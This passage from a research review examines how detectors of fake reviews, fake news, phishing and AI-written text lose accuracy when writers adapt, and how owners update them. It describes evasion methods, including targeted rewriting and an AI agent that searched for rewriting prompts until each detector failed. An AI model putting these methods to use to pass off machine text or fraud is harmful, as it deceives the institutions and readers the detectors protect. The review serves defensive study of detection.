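Rewriting aimed at the word-count classifier reduced its accuracy to chance, but people still did slightly better than chance. Rewriting aimed at people who judge by detail had the opposite effect. The classifier and the people relied on different cues, so changing one cue left the other intact.

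The word-count classifier had low accuracy from the start. It flagged 54% of the true stories as invented in both experiments. After the targeted rewriting, the share of invented stories it flagged fell from 80% to 55%, so it was about as likely to flag a true story as an invented one.

The fine-tuned classifier looks more robust, but the researchers never aimed a rewrite at it. Even unguided rewrites aimed at human readers lowered its detection rate from 80% to 65%, so it missed about 39 more invented stories. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on film reviews in which a program chose word changes to suit a particular fine-tuned RoBERTa model. That model's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell from 94.9% to 40.8%. Fine-tuning doesn't make a classifier immune, and the 71 to 78% accuracy of the classifier tested on invented stories may be due more to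 the aim of the rewriting than to the classifier itself.

The losses probably don't come from changes to the stories' content. A separate group of 244 people rated how well each story followed from the summary it was based on, and they gave the originals and both kinds of targeted rewrite almost the same scores. The experiment doesn't show what happens when honest people have a model polish their stories, as many job applicants or insurance claimants might.

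### What an owner gains from secrecy

These results seem to support keeping a detector private, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that attacks become less effective when the attacker doesn't know the target. But GPT-4o had only one attempt at each story and got no feedback on whether it had worked, while a real scammer can usually try again.

Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Lowd and Meek showed this for spam filters in *Adversarial Learning*, without assuming, as Dalvi and colleagues had, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. The AI agent that Ren and colleagues used against individual detectors also needed only the detectors' decisions.

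A limit on the number of attempts may stop an automated attack but still be far too high to stop a patient person. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research in which people misled a text classifier after about 11 attempts, while some automated attacks took 140,000 queries.

Secrecy can even reduce the owner's accuracy. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied an owner, such as a bank, who designs a classifier to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it. Applicants have to estimate the rule and make only the changes they think they need, so many end up close to the threshold, where a small mistake in their estimate can change the decision. The owner designed the classifier for applicants who know the rule, and can't predict what applicants who are estimating it will do. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in error the price of opacity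 and find that it can be large, both in simulations and with data on loan requests.

The loss from secrecy comes from qualified applicants who misjudge the rule but would have adapted to it successfully if it were public. When a deceiver misjudges the rule, the detector's owner benefits. Honest reviewers rarely write with a filter in mind, so a review site may lose little by keeping its classifier private. A university could lose more if honest students edit their essays to avoid being accused of using AI.

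For most owners, secrecy probably helps by making evasion slower and harder. In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, this means raising the cost of a change. An owner could raise it further by using two judges that rely on different cues, since the rewriting that fooled the word-count classifier did not help fool people. However, nobody in that experiment tried to fool both at once, and the people were only slightly better than chance.

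### Generators and detectors that learn from each other

*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) describes SALF, a system in which a fake news generator and a detector take turns improving. In the detector, copies of a language model debate whether an article is true, and another model judges the debate. The generator rewrites the article in light of the debate. The system changes only the written instructions that guide the models, not their parameters.

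To measure the loss for fixed detectors, Tian and colleagues tested five of them on fake news before and after the rewriting. These are the F1 scores for the fake class, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Fixed detector | Chinese social media posts | English celebrity news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 67.3 → 18.6 | 45.2 → 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 72.3 → 11.2 | 34.0 → 11.9 |
| ENDEF, a small trained model | 71.1 → 49.5 | 61.1 → 58.7 |
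| ARG, a small model that uses a large one's advice | 76.4 → 55.2 | 65.6 → 56.5 |
| ARG-D, a cheaper version of ARG | 74.5 → 36.0 | 61.9 → 50.1 |

The paper reports average falls of 53.4% for the Chinese posts and 34.2% for the English articles, relative to their starting scores. In points, the average falls are about 38 for the Chinese posts and 15 for the English articles.

The prompted language models lost by far the most, while ENDEF lost only 2.4 points on the English articles. The generator had been refined against a debate run by GPT-4o mini, so its rewrites may have worked best on detectors similar to that one. This would fit the finding that rewriting works best on the judge it is meant for. Prompted models may also have lost more because they rely heavily on tone, as in the experiments with restyled news.

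Some of the rewriting may also have made the articles less false. In the one example the paper prints, a celebrity's "outburst" becomes behaviour that "reportedly caused tension", which is a weaker claim. An evaluation found that 98% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, but a detector could reasonably rate a vaguer story as less likely to be fake.

A second round of rewriting lowered ARG's score further. On the Chinese posts, it fell from 76.4 to 55.2 in the first round and to 51.6 in the second. On the English articles, it fell from 65.6 to 56.5 and then to 50.4, so the second drop was two thirds as large as the first. Tian and colleagues conclude that the process was close to converging, but two rounds are too few to be confident of that.

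Updating the detector recovered much less accuracy than rewriting had removed. After one update, SALF's own detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten Chinese fakes, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the English ones, up from 44.9%. The update used information from the generator's instructions, which the owner of a real detector would rarely have. The published scores also imply that this test contained only fakes, because accuracy equals the detection rate and F1 matches the value for perfect precision. The gains may therefore only mean that the updated detector was more likely to label any text as fake.

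In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results from updating the detector. Their generator takes a true article and changes some of its facts while keeping its style. The detector, a trained classifier, reads each article alongside three related passages from a collection of about 811,000 news articles. Over five rounds, the generator receives feedback on what made its fakes detectable, and the detector trains on 500 new fakes and 500 true articles per round.

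Ma and colleagues compared RADAR's detector with one trained once on the same number of fakes, and with one updated every round against a generator that never adapted. They didn't track how much worse one fixed detector performed as the attack improved. In each cell of the table, the first AUROC is for an existing benchmark and the second is for fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which none of the detectors had seen in training.

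| Generator used in training | Trained once | Updated, generator doesn't adapt | Updated, generator adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.70 |

Training against an adapting generator gave the best result in every row and for both sets of fakes, beating training once by about 3 to 11 points. Retraining alone was less reliable, since the detector retrained against an unchanging Gemma did worse than the one trained once. Training against a generator that adapts therefore seems to improve detection of another model's fakes too. But the experiment used one news dataset and one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance. An AUROC of 0.76 is also too low for a platform to remove articles based on the detector alone.

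### The most that a detector can learn from the text

When a detector fails against an adapting writer, its rule may be outdated, or the two kinds of text may have become too similar for any rule to separate. Total variation distance, which sets the lowest possible error, distinguishes these cases. For two sources of text P and Q, it is half the sum, over every possible text x, of the difference between the probabilities that the two sources give it:

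TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is also the largest possible gap between the share of P's texts and the share of Q's texts that fall into any one set. A detector's flags define such a set. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains for AI-text detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest texts that the detector passes, or ½ + ½ × (detection rate − false alarm rate). It follows that

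balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

This restates Schnell's limit on average error in terms of accuracy, as Ren and colleagues do. For example, suppose all reviews fall into three kinds and a detector can't tell apart two reviews of the same kind. The shares in this example are invented.

| Kind of review | Honest | Fake, before rewriting | Fake, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic praise | 50% | 80% | 55% |
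| Praise with specific details | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| Complaint | 20% | 5% | 17% |

Before rewriting, the fake reviews differ from the honest ones by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.30, so balanced accuracy can't exceed 65%. A detector reaches this limit by flagging all generic praise, which flags 80% of the fakes but also wrongly flags 50% of the honest reviews. After rewriting, the differences are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, so TV falls to 0.05 and the limit to 52.5%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

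If the owner allows only 1% false alarms, the limit on the detection rate falls to 31% before rewriting and 6% afterwards. In this example, the detector would do worse than either limit. To keep false alarms at 1% before rewriting, it could flag only one in fifty of the generic reviews, which would catch 1.6% of the fakes.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies a similar limit to AUROC and estimates that the total variation distance between machine and human text shrinks as models improve. Its models are now old, and the distance can still be very large with newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on GPT-5 caught all of GPT-5's rewritten abstracts at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The distance is at least the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so it was at least about 0.99 between those rewrites and human abstracts.

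The same reasoning applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' rewritten stories. The word-count classifier's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by one percentage point, which shows only that TV was at least about 0.01. A better classifier might still have separated the true stories from the invented ones, so the fall to 51% doesn't show that no cues remained in the text. Defeating a fixed detector usually shows only that a writer can change the cues that detector uses.

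### Many texts from one source

A detector can classify writers accurately from many texts even when it can barely classify a single text. In the example after rewriting, 55% of fake reviews and 50% of honest ones are generic praise, so one generic review is hardly evidence of deception. Suppose the shop knows that each account posts only honest reviews or only fake ones, and flags an account if more than 52.5% of its reviews are generic. It would classify about 69% of accounts correctly with 100 reviews each, 84% with 400 and 98% with 1,600, because chance variation in the share shrinks as the number of reviews grows.

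*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if texts are independent and come from the same source, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² texts, where TV is the distance for individual texts. That is about 11 texts at a distance of 0.30 and 400 at 0.05, so a writer who adapts enough to cut the distance to a sixth forces the detector's owner to collect about 36 times as many.

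Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had used a language model to write their apologies, though this could only be seen by comparing the replies.

The result depends on the texts being independent. Schnell points out that more text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector's error will fall to zero. For example, a second paragraph that repeats the first gives the detector no new information. Deceivers can also spread their reviews over many accounts, so the shop doesn't know which ones belong together. And a company that receives a single request for a bank transfer has only that one text to examine.

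### Claims that can be checked

The limit of (1 + TV)/2 applies only to a detector that has nothing but the text. An honest reporter and a liar can both write "The bridge reopened on Tuesday", so the distance between their texts is zero and a detector that reads only that sentence can do no better than guess. Someone who goes to the bridge can check whether the sentence is true. That person compares pairs of a text and a fact, and the distance between the true pairs and the false ones can be 1 even when the texts are identical.

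RADAR's results show a modest version of this. Its fakes keep the style of true articles, and its detectors had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.68 without retrieved passages and 0.74 to 0.76 with them. In two of the three settings, the passages added more than training against an adapting generator did. Ma and colleagues also found that passages sharing little wording with the article made no difference, while those sharing more added about 10 points. Moderately similar passages helped about as much as near copies, so the detector wasn't just looking up the original article.

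A writer can adapt to fact-checking too, for example by making claims that are hard to check. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an interview method that counters this, the Verifiability Approach, in which interviewers ask people for details an investigator could confirm. It reportedly remains effective even when liars know how it works. An honest person can easily name a witness or point to a card payment, while a liar who invents one risks being caught.

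## Whether detectors can be updated fast enough

Retraining helped the simple phishing classifiers that GPT-4o's rewrites had fooled, but the researchers already had labelled examples of those rewrites. Anyone running a detector in practice has to find such examples first, and deceptive texts get through in the meantime. The maintenance view therefore depends on both how long an update takes and how much accuracy it restores.

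### What well-maintained detectors can do

The best evidence that detectors can be kept up to date is an audit of three commercial AI-text detectors that Jabarian and Imas published in August 2025. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including novel excerpts, news stories, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. For comparison, the audit included a free RoBERTa detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

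Each detector scores a text from 0 to 1. Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre, and also tried a single threshold of 0.5 for all texts. The ranges below run from the best to the worst result, across genres and models for the tuned thresholds and across models for the 0.5 threshold.

| Detector | False alarms, tuned | Machine text missed, tuned | False alarms at 0.5 | Machine text missed at 0.5 |
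|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 2.0% | 0% | 1.3 to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 7.0% | 0.7% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7 to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 31 to 78% | 0.5 to 51% | 95% | 0.5 to 1.8% |

The three commercial products did very well, and the detector that nobody had updated since GPT-2 was useless. The companies also train on far more text, so the lack of updates probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

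The tuned results somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts they then tested. This matters most for Originality.ai, whose best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's text. Even if an update only changes the threshold, a detector's owner needs labelled examples of current text to find a better one.

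The audit also ran every machine text through StealthGPT, a humanizer. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the texts in most genres, including 68% of GPT-4.1's product reviews. Pangram missed only 2.5% of those reviews.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that buyers first decide what false alarm rate they can tolerate, then compare how much machine text each detector misses at that rate. This is a sensible way to compare products whose scores mean different things. But their 1,992 human passages are too few to check their strictest limit, one false alarm in 10,000. A detector with no false alarms on that many passages could still have a true rate of about 15 in 10,000.

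Tests from 2026 give similar results for text from newer models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by recently released models, and neither detector made a mistake. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of all three commercial detectors on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt was a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages.

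When Epoch AI instead showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in that style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three, and Pangram missed 25% of it. Epoch AI counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%.

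These tests show how accurate a detector can be once its owner has updated it for the models in use. The newest models in the 2025 audit came out in May, three months before the audit was published, so the companies had time to train on their output. The tests are weak evidence of a detector's accuracy in the weeks after a model's release.

### Ten weeks to catch up with GPT-5.4

Ren and colleagues tested Pangram soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. They had the model rewrite 100 scientific abstracts and counted an abstract as detected if Pangram classified it as written or assisted by AI. Pangram detected 34 of the 100. It detected nearly all rewrites of the same abstracts by older models and flagged none of the human originals.

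The company had reported the opposite in a post dated one day after GPT-5.4's release. *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) states that Pangram flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples from the model, or 99.5%, without having trained on any of its text. It also reports that Pangram made no errors in an initial test with ten prompts.

Chance can't explain a gap between 34% and 99.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that their texts may have differed in length, or that their prompt and subject may have been unlike those in Pangram's training data. The second explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that scientific writing is unusually hard to detect. Masrour also made the 1,141 samples with Pangram's own system for generating synthetic text. If Pangram's training data came from similar prompts, the test samples differed from it only in the model that wrote them. Both figures may well be correct. If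 so, a company's own test on release day can miss a failure that affects some of its customers immediately.

On 13 May, Pangram released version 3.3 and acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text by the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released a corrected version, 3.3.2, on 18 May. Ren and colleagues retested the GPT-5.4 abstracts with 3.3.2 and found a large improvement.

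Pangram 3.1 came out on 16 January (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*), and version 3.2 followed six weeks later, on 27 February (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). GPT-5.4 was released a week after that, and customers then waited 69 days, or about ten weeks, for version 3.3. Plagiarism Detector's promise of four weeks would be much faster, but nobody seems to have measured whether vendors keep such promises.

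Pangram says version 3.3 of its detector improved more than fourfold on version 3.2 for text from Claude Opus 4.7. If this refers to the share of text detected, version 3.2 caught less than a quarter of that model's text in the company's tests. If it refers to misses, the old detection rate could have been much higher. Pangram also says version 3.3 caught twice as many humanized texts as version 3.2, which therefore can't have caught more than half of them. Nine months earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to the humanizer StealthGPT. The Decoder reports that the next major version, Pangram 4, catches the AI component in 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers. Updates restore accuracy, but an audit of a detector can go out of date within a year.

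By a rough calculation, a detector that takes ten weeks to repair would be unreliable on OpenAI's newest model about a sixth of the time. After GPT-5, OpenAI released seven versions in a little over ten months, or about one every six weeks. If one release in ten makes a detector fail, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, a failure would occur about once every 60 weeks and last for the ten weeks of repair. This estimate rests on two failures and one repair, and may be too optimistic. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors had no trouble with GPT-5.4 once trained on GPT-5, so their count can treat a release as harmless even though Pangram fails on it.

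### Learning from the texts under judgment

Much of the delay comes from collecting and labelling examples. Test-time adaptation avoids most of this work by updating the detector with the unlabelled texts it is currently classifying. Ren and colleagues argue that this suits AI-text detection because machine texts resemble one another. A thousand texts that share the same new features form a recognisable group, even though any one of them may be hard to classify alone.

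Their main method needs labelled examples of only one class, such as human writing. An example with invented figures shows how it works:

1. The owner takes 1,000 texts that people certainly wrote and a batch of 1,000 current texts of unknown origin.
2. A classifier learns to tell the known human texts from the batch, and gives each text a score for how human it looks.
3. The owner estimates how much of the batch is human. Suppose 20% of known human texts, kept aside for this purpose, score above 0.9, compared with 5% of the batch. If no machine text scores that high, the human share of the batch is 5/20, or 25%.
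4. The owner sets aside the 250 most human-looking texts in the batch and treats the other 750 as machine-written. The classifier trains again on the known human texts and these 750, which gives a new boundary.
5. The owner repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

To see why this can work, let λ be the human share of the batch and p the share of its machine texts that the classifier labels as human. If the classifier labels all human texts correctly, it labels λ + (1 − λ)p of the batch as human. That total is smallest when p is zero, so a classifier that labels all the known human texts as human, but as little of the batch as possible, has to reject the machine texts. The argument holds for any λ, and even if someone designed the machine texts to fool the previous detector. It requires that the known human texts resemble the human texts in the batch, and that some rule exists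 that separates human from machine texts.

Ren and colleagues also tried a version that keeps labelled machine texts from older models, and another that updates continuously. In the continuous version, one network both classifies texts and predicts hidden words in them. It continues to train on the prediction task using incoming texts, which don't need labels, and this updates the part of the network that both tasks share.

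Adaptation helped when the language model changed. A conventional detector trained on Llama 3.3's text recognised only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Adaptive detectors given unlabelled text from gpt-oss-120b did about as well as detectors trained on labelled text from it.

### Three rounds of evasion

In the harder test, the AI agent wrote prompts for rewriting text to get past particular detectors. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary rewrites by gpt-oss-120b but only 27% after the agent targeted it, if a verdict of "AI-assisted" counts as half a detection. The adaptive detector caught 93% of the same kind of text.

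Over three rounds, Ren and colleagues retrained a conventional detector on labelled text from every earlier round, and the agent then attacked the new version. In the final round, this detector caught 49% of the machine-written sentences, while the adaptive one caught 99%. The published accuracies imply that both wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, so the adaptive detector didn't catch more machine text by wrongly flagging more human text. A 10% false alarm rate would still be far too high to justify accusing anyone based on one sentence.

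Retraining made evasion harder. The agent needed about 10 candidate prompts to defeat Pangram, 15 to defeat the conventional detector in the second round and 35 in the third. But 35 attempts is a small number for a program, and the agent still found a prompt that worked in every round.

The adaptive detector's advantage came from seeing the new rewrites before judging others like them. Without a fresh batch, it could also lose to the agent. The comparison therefore measures how much an owner gains from learning about an attack immediately. A small amount of the new text in the batch was enough in these experiments, and training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A commercial detector is much larger, but the gap between 20 minutes and ten weeks suggests that much of the repair time could be avoidable.

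The rewrites seem to have been usable. GPT-5.5 compared samples with the originals and found that most prompts preserved the content well. One prompt led to more additions and omissions, but these didn't explain which texts escaped detection.

### When honest writing changes

New machine text is easy to obtain, but keeping up with human writing is harder. Without newer human text, a detector can get worse at recognizing human writing. The conventional detector that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 went from recognizing 85.9% of human sentences to 73.4% by 2020.

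For this problem, the adaptive method was reversed, with machine text as the known class and the batch supplying current human writing. The adaptive detector recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020, while a version that also used labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%. However, the adaptive detector was worse than the conventional one at catching machine text.

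The same drift can distort research on how much people use AI. A common method estimates the machine-written share of a collection from its word frequencies. When the method used human text from 2010 as its reference, it estimated that machines had written 2.3% of sentences in 2010 abstracts and 15.1% in 2020 abstracts, although the true share was close to zero in both years. In a separate analysis, conventional detectors trained on 2020 text found a rise in AI use by 2025 that was more than three times as large as the adaptive detector's estimate. The true figure is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, which suggests that a large and varied training set can offset the drift for now.

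Recent human writing for updating a detector is hard to collect, because anything published since late 2022 may come from a language model. Using a detector to screen out the machine text would be circular, since it would also discard the human texts it mistakes for machine text. Paying people to write new texts solves only part of the problem, because paid writing differs from what people write for their own purposes. Even people who write without a language model may be picking up phrases from the machine text they read.

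This shortage affects the audits too. Jabarian and Imas used human text from before 2020, and Epoch AI used text from before 2022. The low false alarm rates they found are good evidence for older writing, but the rates for human writing from 2026 could be higher.

### Estimating AI use with a changing detector

In their October 2026 study of the web, Visokay and colleagues wanted to track the share of machine-written pages from 2019 to 2026, but the detectors' error rates could change over the same period.

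They estimated false alarms from web pages collected before 2022, when almost no page was machine-written. Their main detector, a free model from Pangram, had a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags seem to be errors, because the commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of the 20,100 old pages it checked, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged.

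Old web pages contain no machine-written text, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector misses it. The researchers instead estimated the miss rate from collections of text with known authors, leaving out any collection that a detector had trained on. Including one such collection would have raised the free model's apparent detection rate on fully machine-written English from 72.5% to 89.9%, and lowered the estimated share of machine-written text on the web by about 20%.

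They then allowed both error rates to shift once after 2021 and stay at the new level. Because the size of the shift is unknown, they modeled it as a random quantity that is probably small. A typical shift would move a false alarm rate of 4.5% to somewhere between about 2.8 and 7.2%, and a detection rate of 72.5% to somewhere between about 67 and 77%. This uncertainty carries over into the final estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained machine-written or machine-edited text.

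A single, modest shift can't represent a sudden failure when a new model is released. The correction divides by the difference between the detection and false alarm rates, so an unnoticed failure could change the result greatly. For example, if the detector flagged 25% of English-only pages (an invented figure), a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72.5% would put the true share at about 30%. If new models had lowered the detection rate to 50%, the true share would be about 45%. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that they can distinguish a fall in detection from a fall in AI use only by assuming how large the shift is likely to be.

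The second detector, Binoculars, provided little check on the first because, according to the fitted model, it flagged machine-written web pages about as often as human ones. The 24% estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector. The true share is higher if that detector has become worse at recognising text from new models, and lower if it now flags more human writing than the fitted model allows for.

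### What adaptation needs

A detector can be adapted only if its owner has a batch of texts for it to learn from. A review site receives thousands of reviews, but a finance department may receive only one fraudulent transfer request. An email provider can combine messages from many customers, though the first few victims of a new campaign would still have little protection.

The machine texts in the batch also have to resemble one another, though Ren and colleagues found that adaptation still worked fairly well on a mixture of texts from several models. But a writer can avoid the common style. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning models to imitate a specific author reduced Pangram's detection rate to 3%. If every text in a batch imitated a different author, there might be no group of similar texts large enough to learn from.

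Updating a detector also depends on machine text still differing from human writing in some way. In these experiments, a detector trained on the right examples could separate human from machine text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time. If the two became indistinguishable, updating would fail, as would any other method.

The method also treats anything unlike the known class as belonging to the other class. If the known human texts are old and human writing has changed, the detector may treat new human habits as signs of a machine. Ren and colleagues didn't test what happens when human and machine writing change at once, as they do for most detector owners. The same problem may affect one of their additional tests, in which adaptation raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.95 when the subject changed from news to recipes. As they describe the set-up, only the machine texts were recipes and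 the human texts in the batch were still news, so the detector could have learned to recognise recipes rather than machine writing.

Finally, a deceiver can send the detector texts meant to change what it learns. Ren and colleagues mention this risk, known as data poisoning, but don't test it.

### Where labels for deceit would come from

All these experiments concern detecting whether a person or a model wrote a text. Half of the examples need no labeling by hand, because a detector's owner can have a model generate as much machine text as necessary. Fake reviews generated this way, however, may not resemble the ones that scammers post.

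The owner of a deception classifier could try to adapt it by using verified honest reviews as the known class. The classifier would then pick out reviews in the current batch that differ from them. Those might be a wave of fakes, but they could also be honest reviews that cover a new kind of product or that customers had polished with a new model. To avoid mistaking these for fakes, the verified set would have to include recent, machine-polished reviews, and someone would have to establish that each customer was sincere.

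Deceptive and honest texts also overlap more than machine and human texts do. In the smartphone experiment by Soldner and colleagues, where only honesty differed, the classifier was right 60 to 70% of the time. This overlap skews the estimate of how much of the batch is honest. Suppose half the reviews in a batch are honest, and 20% of honest reviews and 10% of fakes score above 0.9 for honesty. Then 15% of the batch scores above 0.9, and the method estimates an honest share of 15/20, or 75%. It would set aside 75% of the reviews as honest when only 50% are, and train on a distorted picture of the rest.

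Labels also come from confirmed cases of deception, as when victims report phishing, fact-checkers examine stories, or investigators sometimes expose sellers of fake reviews. These labels arrive after the harm and cover only deception that somebody noticed. Suppose a site receives 100 fake reviews, confirms 60 in a familiar style and misses 40 in a new one. If it retrains with every unconfirmed review labelled honest, the classifier learns to treat the new style as a sign of honesty. Leaving those reviews unlabelled is safer, but the adaptive method then assumes that the 60 confirmed fakes are typical of all 100.

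A site could get more representative labels by choosing reviews at random and investigating each one thoroughly, including those its classifier passed. The number of texts to investigate depends on how common deception is. Estimating a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 deceptive texts, which means investigating 1,000 reviews if one in ten is fake, or 100,000 emails if one in 1,000 is phishing. The estimate would apply only to deception from the period sampled.

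## Signals that do not depend on the wording

A mail provider can check which server sent an email, a shop can check whether a reviewer bought the product, and a news story can be compared with what happened. Rewording the text doesn't change any of these facts. If such signals catch enough deception, it matters less that text classifiers lose accuracy while their owners collect new labels. But each signal can mislead, and language models make some of them nearly as easy to fake as the wording.

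### Where an email comes from

Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line. Three later standards address this. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against the domain owner's published key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain the reader sees in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

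A better-written email doesn't give a phisher access to the bank's servers or its secret DKIM signing key. The DKIM signature covers the text, but only to reveal changes made after signing, and a phisher rewrites the email before sending it.

These checks establish which domain sent an email, not whether the sender is honest. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *PiMRef* that a phisher can register a domain, set up authentication for it and pass every check. They found that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, a public collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address. Authentication may be one reason the share is so low, since receivers reject many forged emails before anyone can collect them.

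A filter can also check the age of the sender's domain. An urgent security warning from a four-day-old domain is suspicious however well it is written. A phisher can get around this check by buying domains and waiting a few months before using them, which costs little money but takes time. Filtering by age may also block email from new businesses, but a filter that relies only on reputation may let a phisher's new domain through because it has no bad record yet.

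Link inspection checks where a link leads. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) lists typical features, such as the length of the web address, the number of subdomains and whether the address uses a bare IP number instead of a name. A filter can also follow the link and examine the page, unless the phisher hides the real page from automated visitors. Link features can become outdated too. Fernando and Komninos trained a detector only on web addresses, and within three years it lost more than half of its ability to separate phishing from legitimate addresses.

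### Comparing the claimed sender with the real one

PiMRef checks whether the sender's domain belongs to the organisation that an email claims to come from, which authentication does not establish. A small language model identifies the organisation, and PiMRef looks up its official domains in a database of 3,650 organisations. It flags the email if the sender's domain isn't among them and the text asks the reader to do something, such as click a link. An invitation that claims to be from the computing conference ACM CCS but comes from ccs.xyz would fail this test. If the email claims to come from a colleague, PiMRef checks whether the sender and recipient share a domain.

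Liu, Teoh and colleagues compared PiMRef with RSpamd, a widely used spam filter, and with GPT-4 prompted to look for phishing. The table shows detection rates, with false alarm rates in the last row:

| Test emails | PiMRef | RSpamd | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazario phishing, 2015–2023 | 91.2% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| PhishPot, 2023–2024 | 93.1% | 46.7% | 100% |
| SpearMail, written by a language model | 86.4% | 0.3% | 76.0% |
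| SpearBot, written by a language model | 84.1% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| Legitimate emails | 1.2% | 3.9% | 9.9% |

The rules RSpamd applied most often concern faults in delivery and formatting, such as a date in the past. The SpearMail emails never passed through a phisher's servers, so they would have few such faults, which may explain RSpamd's collapse better than a failure to recognise machine writing. A test like this can't measure how much a sender's bad record helps a filter. Still, when the team sent 87 similar emails to three volunteers, the university's filter caught only 3 and PiMRef caught them all.

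In two of its tests on machine-written phishing, the team kept only emails that imitate real organisations, which favours PiMRef. It discarded 5,758 of the 20,430 emails generated for SpearMail because the organisations in them didn't exist. It also used only the 2,529 emails that imitated real organisations from the 8,308 phishing emails that Pajola and colleagues had generated. PiMRef caught 84% of those 2,529, but if it had missed all the others, it would have caught only about 25% of the full set. A phisher can therefore avoid the check by inventing a company, but loses the trust that a familiar name brings.

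Real phishing was rare in the volunteers' mailboxes. The reported precision of 90.3% fits 93 correct flags and 10 false alarms, but 87 of the correct flags were for emails the researchers had planted. Without those, 6 of 16 flags would have been correct. Ten false alarms in more than 9,000 emails is still a low rate. In a larger set of legitimate mail, the false alarms were typically newsletters sent through another company's domain, such as one from the US tax authority sent through govdelivery.com. Exempting the ten most frequent of these senders would have removed 216 of the 250 false alarms.

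### Purchases and account histories

Purchase verification shows that an account bought the product it reviews, but not that the reviewer is sincere, since a seller can refund a real customer in return for a five-star review.

Purchase verification matters more now that text is cheap, as an example with partly invented figures shows. Suppose the seller of a $20 product refunds a customer in full for a fake review. The shop keeps a 15% fee of $3, and making and shipping the product costs $5, so each fake review with a verified purchase costs the seller $8 plus the cost of the text. A paid writer charged $1 a review in the 2011 hotel study, while GPT-4 cost about $0.03 a review in the later one. Switching to GPT-4 therefore cuts the seller's total cost by 11%, from $9.00 to $8.03, compared with a 97% cut, from $1.00 to $0.03, on a site where anyone can post. This supports the warning by Meng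 and colleagues about sites without trustworthy purchase verification.

A long account history takes time to build. A language model can fill a new account with harmless reviews, but it can't make the account older. Someone who hijacks an account immediately gets its age, its past reviews and perhaps its purchase history.

### Networks of reviewers

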